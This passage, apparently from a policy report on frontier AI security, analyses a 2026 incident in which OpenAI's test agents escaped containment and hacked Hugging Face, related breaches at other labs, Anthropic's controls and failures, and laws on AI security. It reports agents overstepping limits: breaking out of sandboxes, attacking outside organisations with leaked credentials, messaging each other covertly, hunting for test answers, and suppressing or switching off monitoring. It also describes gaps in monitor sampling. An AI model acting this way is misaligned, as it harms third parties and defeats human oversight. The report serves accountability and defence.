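The measures work best together. In May 2025, xAI's review rule would have been much harder to bypass if the servers had accepted only signed prompts and the signing system had required two people's approval. Companies need an exception for emergencies, since an engineer who finds Grok praising Hitler in the middle of the night should not have to wait for a colleague's approval to switch it off. They could cover most such cases by letting one person disable a feature or restore the last approved prompt, but not write a new one.

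None of these checks measures how a model behaves. A provider can measure that by running each new prompt or update on a fixed set of test conversations, then releasing it to a small share of users before everyone else. Test conversations that included hateful threads might well have exposed the July problem, because the old instructions made Grok imitate the people it was answering. The same tests would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless one of the conversations happened to contain the trigger.

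## When a provider's own models break in: Hugging Face and the consequences

Testing a model before release can catch a faulty update, but the test can also do damage. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, and OpenAI took several more days to find out that its own models were responsible.

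### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from late May. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of the later security response did not learn how serious this was |
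| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff | Suspicious traffic from a cybersecurity test | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Signs that someone had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and let tests resume on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its production systems | Removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July |
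| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's notice | Asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack |

Staff investigating the alert of 27 June discovered that agents were leaving each other messages. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next alert did not understand what these messages meant. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had been weak at escalating early warnings and that this had contributed to the incident.

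When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its data on 17 July, OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, says that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Both accounts are accurate. OpenAI did find the agents in its own systems, but it did so three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and it needed Hugging Face's help to link the agents to the break-in.

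### What Hugging Face lost and had to rebuild

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took several credentials and some internal data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the cybersecurity tests. They were looking for the answers to the tests, which probably limited the harm to customers. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset, where others could copy it.

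Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models and datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. This mattered more than the stolen repositories, because an altered model or package could have spread the attack to many developers.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to change their access keys. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports that, according to California's later lawsuit, the attack lasted two and a half days and the company's security team then spent two weeks working on it full time. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

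### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to sort through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services. Safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

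The absence of a provider's filters helped the victim here, although it also makes stolen weights dangerous. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety filters, and advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treats the episode as an example of the two countries' dependence on each other in AI, because the attacking models were American and the one used in defence was Chinese.

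After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Joining before the attack could have solved the problem, because a company that has to apply during an intrusion loses hours when it most needs them.

### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI announced its involvement one day after discovering it, but gave few details. At a press event two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, Fortune reported. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

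Hugging Face then published a 23-page reconstruction. OpenAI contributed to it, but its own update that day was seven bullet points long, as Fortune noted. In the update, OpenAI clarified that the "pre-release model" mentioned in its first announcement was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests.

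The full report followed on 26 August, more than five weeks after the first announcement. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page independent analysis. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the days when OpenAI failed to notice agents attacking its own network. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why nobody intervened earlier.

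### Other companies and an Australian portal

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The tests had been wrongly configured and went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A company that runs this many tests can't treat that rate as negligible, and it is unlikely to find the cases by reading a small sample.

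Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that in October the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. These cases support OpenAI's argument that the problem affects the whole industry, though they vary widely in severity.

Outside testing firms such as Irregular make it harder to say who is responsible. The firm that sets up a test may control its internet connection, while the provider decides which of the model's safeguards to switch off. Each may assume the other has handled containment. Their contract should therefore specify who checks the environment, who watches the run and who has the authority to stop it.

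OpenAI's agents had also reached Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California says the agents accessed non-public data on Australian government sites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government, and a hearing in Australia followed.

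The delay matters because a victim can't protect anyone from a breach it doesn't know about. Breach-reporting laws usually place the duty to report on whoever holds the data. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline, for instance, starts only when that organisation becomes aware of the breach. A provider that discovers the break-in through its own test records may be the only party that knows about it.

### Inquiries and a lawsuit

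By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). That month, a coalition of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show it had such tests under control. On 24 August, Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws.

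US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. At the end of the month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies. That inquiry is less clearly a consequence of the breach, because Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

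States increased their pressure on OpenAI in November. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department subpoenaed the company, whose conversion to a for-profit the department had approved a year earlier. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

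Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The figure is OpenAI's own count and does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is right, outsiders can't assess more than 50 of the incidents. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a 14-page letter and no documents, and later sent redacted correspondence and material that was already public.

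OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The fines could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, so the total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements or affected people. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices, which could affect how OpenAI develops every later model.

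### Paused training and another escape

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold for more than two weeks. It said this caused significant cost and delays. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also reassigned about 150 engineers.

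OpenAI's pause did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent left its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened.

In August, OpenAI had announced that staff who received one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they could not confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was one of these, the response took about four times as long as the new rule allowed. Detection had improved greatly since the summer, but the company still depended on someone deciding to stop the activity. OpenAI announced a further training pause five days later, and California says the pause ended on 1 October.

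OpenAI also reported that month that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Bonta's summary in Newsday. He added that OpenAI found, in research published a month later, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both findings cast doubt on a safety plan that depends mainly on watching the agents.

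### Were the safeguards sloppy?

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. The AI critic Marcus argued in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that society is fixing AI's problems after they appear when it should be thinking ahead.

OpenAI described a rare combination of circumstances: the agents used several previously unknown flaws, and the company had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could attack. In later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This supports the claim that OpenAI's public products are much safer than the tested models, but the tested models needed stricter containment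 because they lacked those safeguards.

OpenAI already had software that read many agents' reasoning and raised an alarm at signs of misconduct, but it did not run this software on the tests that led to the attack. The need for a realistic test doesn't explain this either, because monitoring would not have required the models to refuse anything or made the tests easier. Nobody was reading when one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, possibly outside the intended scope.

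OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It improved that monitoring with hindsight, so the version available in July might have done worse. Even an earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, because people had already received one on 27 June and decided to let the test continue.

The test encouraged the agents to keep looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Very hard tasks are reasonable in a test of a model's limits, but OpenAI gave the agents too little reason to stop when a task seemed impossible. It has since tried to change this in training.

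"Sloppy" therefore fairly describes how OpenAI supervised the tests and handled the early alerts. It is a less fair description of the isolated environment, which OpenAI had tested and which failed partly because of unknown flaws in another company's software. The incidents at other companies suggest that OpenAI's rivals had also underestimated their models, but they do not excuse OpenAI for resuming its tests two days after it found that someone had taken over an internal service.

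### Did early disclosure help or hurt?

Hugging Face benefited from publishing its notice before it knew who was behind the attack. The notice gave users a chance to change their keys and prompted OpenAI's first contact. OpenAI's security staff would probably have found the connection anyway, because the stolen files contained Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI's disclosure had obvious drawbacks, giving critics more material than a shorter report would have. State officials demanded its records within two weeks, and California's lawsuit draws on dates and admissions that the company itself had published. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described details so strange and unsettling that the episode already ranked among the biggest shocks in AI's history.

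But OpenAI could hardly have kept its part in the attack secret the way it did with the 2023 theft of its internal discussions. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation and might soon have identified the company. If Hugging Face or the FBI had named OpenAI first, the company would have had to explain both the attack and its silence. The quick announcement also allowed other providers to search their records, and Anthropic published its findings nine days later.

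The incidents that OpenAI did not publish may hurt it more in court than those it did. In its complaint, California contrasts the 27 public incidents with the more than 80 that the company admitted to investigators, and alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the extent of its violations. OpenAI might answer that many of the unpublished incidents were minor, but it would have to describe them to be convincing. Other providers could conclude from the lawsuit that they should publish every incident or keep fewer written records. Regulators can encourage publication by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, and can make keeping fewer records much riskier by requiring complete test logs.

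## Security programmes in practice: Anthropic, its rivals and the law

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Outsiders can rarely check such a charge, because most of what they know about a frontier AI provider's security comes from the provider. Anthropic has published a detailed report on its controls, five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, and long risk reports, so readers can at least compare its plans with what later went wrong.

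### Anthropic's measures and the attacks they stop

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company could not rule out that the model needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It filters what the model tells users and protects the weights with more than 100 controls, which Anthropic aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

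Anthropic planned for six kinds of attack: taking over an employee's device, corrupting software or a supplier, breaking into offices or coercing staff, breaking into cloud services, turning limited access into wider access, and moving model weights out of the company's systems.

Two-party authorisation protects against a thief who has taken over one employee's account. Anyone at Anthropic who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires. A stolen password is therefore not enough to get access.

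If an intruder gets past this step, a limit on outgoing data slows the copying. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before staff noticed. Its report gives no figure, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data normally leaves its systems, which makes unusual transfers easier to recognise.

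Anthropic employees' computers run only programs on an approved list. This stops much simple malware, such as a program hidden in an email attachment. It would do less against a poisoned library like LiteLLM, because the approved program that runs Python code would load the library. To guard against such attacks, Anthropic scans and verifies the packages it uses. It also requires a cryptographic signature on changes to its most sensitive code, and additional reviewers for some of those changes, which makes it harder for an intruder with one developer's account to insert malicious code. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which saves people time, though its reliability is doubtful when it reviews code it wrote itself.

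Anthropic separates its networks so that an intruder on an office laptop can't go straight to the machines that hold the weights. By August 2026, it also required employees with powerful cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour, and it blocked sensitive operations from unapproved locations. The security blog ai.rud.is describes these two controls in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its reading of the company's 186-page report. The controls make stolen login tokens like those Hacktron used at OpenAI less useful.

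Central logs and automatic alerts are meant to catch an intruder who has passed the other barriers. Anthropic also planned to use files of fake model weights as traps, a control it announced in October 2024 and kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). No employee has a reason to open these files, so any access is a strong sign of an intruder.

The same plans included several levels of staff clearance, a programme to encourage reports of insider risk, and regular office sweeps for hidden devices, which could find a recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and its 2025 report describes office security only in general terms, so outsiders don't know how often it sweeps its offices.

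Suppliers that run Anthropic's models on their own machines must have equivalent controls, including a second login step, code review and protection against insiders. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic also set requirements that outside testing firms must meet before they run an unreleased model without its cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic also pays outside specialists to attack its systems. In 2025 it held certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which involve audits of a company's security controls and risk management. Many software companies have these certifications, and they do not show whether a skilled group could steal a terabyte of model weights. Audits of an early design for ASL-3 were more relevant to that risk and led to changes. At that time, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10%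 that Anthropic's policy anticipated.

To defend against distillation, Anthropic shows users summaries of a model's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens the comments Fable writes between actions. Anthropic tested this by training other models on the resulting transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

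### Attackers outside the programme

ASL-3 covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that use the same methods against many targets. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop a state that targets the company specifically. The standard also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws.

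ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, which should withstand insiders. ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, meaning people who have no access to the systems that process weights and can't request it. Anyone who has that access or can request it counts as a "sophisticated" insider, whatever their technical skill. ASL-3 therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights, although two-party authorisation still hinders them.

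Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 and widened the exclusion in version 2.2 of the policy. The record of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when many people can use an unfiltered model, and Anthropic thought a widely shared trick for bypassing the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of a theft.

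This argument holds if the thief keeps the file, but it is weaker if the thief publishes it, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA, because one employee would then have given everyone the unfiltered model. The company also narrowed its standard just when it had to meet it, which looks bad but doesn't mean the narrower standard was wrong for the model of that time.

Anthropic repeated in August 2026 that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown flaws, and added that no frontier AI provider could stop them yet. It expects stopping them to get harder for three reasons. The company is adding computing centres, and some of its suppliers have less mature security than others. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of obtaining its models' abilities, such as distillation.

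### Gaps between the plan and the practice

The August report is also the best public source on failures. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, which let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This is probably the same episode that Bloomberg's unnamed source described, since the place and timing fit. If so, the intruders needed a key as well as the model's address. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but it heard through an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

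Nobody reached the weights, and the controls that protect them were largely irrelevant to a supplier's faulty platform. Cathedral's later break-in through business software also bypassed ASL-3. Both cases support Anthropic's description of weight protection as only one part of its security.

Anthropic discovered another gap on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from its human-feedback suppliers, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of dangerous use. It then had to correct its February risk report, which had rated the danger as very low before anyone knew about the gap.

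The third failure involved Anthropic's own agents. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record that could confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

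Much of the existing monitoring works by sampling. Anthropic checks a quarter of the important actions that its common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal requests in which a model uses tools. If the monitor chooses at random, an agent that makes 100 such requests has an 82% chance of having none of them checked. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all happened among these rarely checked requests. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

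Anthropic also wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had chosen to have nothing kept. It argues that an attack may consist of many requests that look harmless individually. It caught thieves who were using a customer's stolen key against that customer only because it compared requests over time. However, an intruder could steal the retained data too.

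Anthropic disclosed these failures itself. A rival with a shorter list of published failures may have better security or may simply have disclosed less.

### What the policy of February 2026 changed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

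The most demanding security level appears only in the second list, where Anthropic recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It also recommends restricting insiders, including a company's chief executive. thezvi welcomed both points in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its own plan, however, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, for the new-weapons threshold. For automated research, it promises monitoring and research projects on stronger security, but no particular security level.

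Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it says, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The argument applies better to deciding whether to build a model than to deciding how to guard it. A company that protects its weights well prevents their theft whatever its rivals do. But the protection is less useful if a thief can get a similar model elsewhere, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind.

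Anthropic has retained some conditional promises. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if competitors with such models all have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack information about its rivals' progress or security, so it may seldom have clear enough evidence to trigger either promise.

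### Moving targets

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has published dated, non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One project was to test how its research would work on the isolated networks that the SL5 draft requires. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the initial analysis was due on 15 May 2026, but the company moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more immediate improvements. At that time it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

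By October it was more optimistic. It had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic's main security goal is to make a long list of improvements to its internal systems, such as protection for its own data centres. It aims to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models that most need protection could arrive several months before much of that protection is complete.

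In another completed project, on tampering, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that staff can detect whether an intruder has swapped in an altered model. As part of this work, it began signing all the text its models produce internally, which exposed one harmless fault. Like the signatures on files, these measures can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the company approved them.

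Anthropic also wants to have complete central records of its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage or altered training. This would address the missing records in the case of the deleted jobs. The records would be worth stealing, because they would describe much of the company's know-how.

### What rivals promise

Anthropic's main competitors have published similar policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The table compares their 2025 versions with Anthropic's policy of July 2026. Companies often revise these policies, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

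| Provider | Stated security target | What triggers stronger measures | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers and basic insiders; SL4 only as advice to the industry | Help with weapons, or automated research | Review of risk reports in some cases; a yearly check of procedures |
| OpenAI | Its own "High" and "Critical" standards, with no RAND level | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Independent security audits among its listed controls |
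| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Defined dangerous abilities; SL4 for automated AI research | Outside experts where Google finds it appropriate |
| Meta | Prevention of hacking and theft as far as feasible and commercially practicable | A model that reaches its "critical" risk level | Outside experts where Meta finds it appropriate |
| xAI | A motivated non-state attacker | Mainly test results on harmful behaviour, which lead to model safeguards | Possible access for vetted outsiders |

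Google's targets are the easiest to compare because they use RAND's scale. Google recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders or criminal syndicates, so Google's target is lower than Anthropic's stated target for a similar danger. Google also noted that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. Anthropic relied on the same argument when it rewrote its policy.

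Meta's condition leaves it a lot of freedom, since it decides which measures are commercially practicable. xAI's target is less firm than it sounds, because its description of the attacker fits both a lone hobbyist and a well-funded criminal group.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model at the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet defined the security such a model would need, and the framework called for a halt to further development until it had. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Restrictions on release alone would not stop such a model from doing damage inside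 the company, as the Hugging Face attack had demonstrated a month earlier.

### Independent ratings

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

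These scores rate companies' documents, which may not match their practices. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or guard its weights carefully but describe this only briefly and vaguely.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, uses a broader mix of evidence for its AI Safety Index. In the winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades cover safety as a whole, so they don't rank the companies' security. For part of the evidence, Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies a survey about their current practices, keeping the previous edition's questions so that readers could compare results over time. A survey can bring out details that a company hasn't published, but the company chooses what to disclose.

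### Why outsiders propose audits

Anthropic's missing filters show why a written policy is weak evidence that a safeguard is working. The policy required the filters, the company believed they were on, and it published a risk rating on that basis. An auditor who sent test requests through a supplier's account might have noticed the problem on the first day, but reading the policy more carefully would not have revealed it.

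The August risk report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's weights, with caveats on six of them. Anthropic removed the caveats from the public version, and readers can't tell which six controls they concern. The company has a good reason for these redactions, since a full list of weaknesses would help thieves, but the public then has to trust it on how well the controls work.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes giving independent auditors secure access to such non-public information so that they can verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Customers and regulators could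 then see from the level how much an auditor had checked.

Giving auditors this access creates a security risk, because an auditor's laptop could hold a list of weaknesses at several rival companies. Auditors would have to work on the provider's premises or meet security standards close to the provider's own. They also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they examine.

Under Anthropic's rules, an outside reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for its success. The reviewer may publish its disagreements as long as it protects confidential information. However, the policy requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that the public can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body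 that oversees the company, can also request a review. The yearly compliance check examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

METR has already reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but argued that the company had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This kind of review tests the reasoning in a report, but a security audit would also have to test whether the locks, logs and approvals described in the report work.

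### Legal duties

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on them.

| Law | Who it covers | Duty on security | Reporting | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
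| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a safety framework | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

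The European duty is the most direct because it covers the protection itself, not only what a company writes about it. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show they comply. A company that signs the Code must name the attackers its security should stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders, and choose measures to match. It must also send the EU's AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days.

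Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to show in another way that it meets the Act. It is unclear whether Anthropic can exclude employees with access to the weights from the threats it defends against, since its security goal has to cover insiders. The Commission could accept a partial defence as adequate for today's models, or demand more as models become more capable.

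California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe in a published framework how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This covers both tampering with weights and stealing them, but not changes to a system prompt, such as Grok's. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but a developer that breaks its framework can be fined. The risk of a fine makes the framework more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses these requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy, so the goals in that policy are not automatically enforceable in California.

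SB 53's reporting duty has a large gap because unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that lost a copy of its best model to a foreign state might have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt. Under the EU's Code, the theft itself would trigger a report.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will be much shorter than California's usual 15 days. Early reports often contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first statement about Mixpanel did, but they give other companies time to look for the same attacker. Illinois will go further on verification by requiring audits from 2028. If those auditors can examine systems as well as documents, they could check the kind of claims that SB 53 only requires companies to publish.

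The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings breaks no duty under it and faces no fine. It may still have some legal effect, because a company that tells customers it follows the accord when it doesn't could face a claim for misleading them, like California's against OpenAI.

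## What breaches cost, and whether that makes security worth paying for

Frontier AI providers might protect their systems even without a legal duty to do so, because a failure would hurt their business. Outsiders had few figures to test that idea until autumn 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell its shares to the public, which included its revenue, its losses and more than 90 pages of risks.

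### Security as a condition of doing business

A company normally weighs security against other uses of its money. The case for treating it as a core requirement instead is that a frontier provider can't stay in business without it, just as an airline can't without maintenance.

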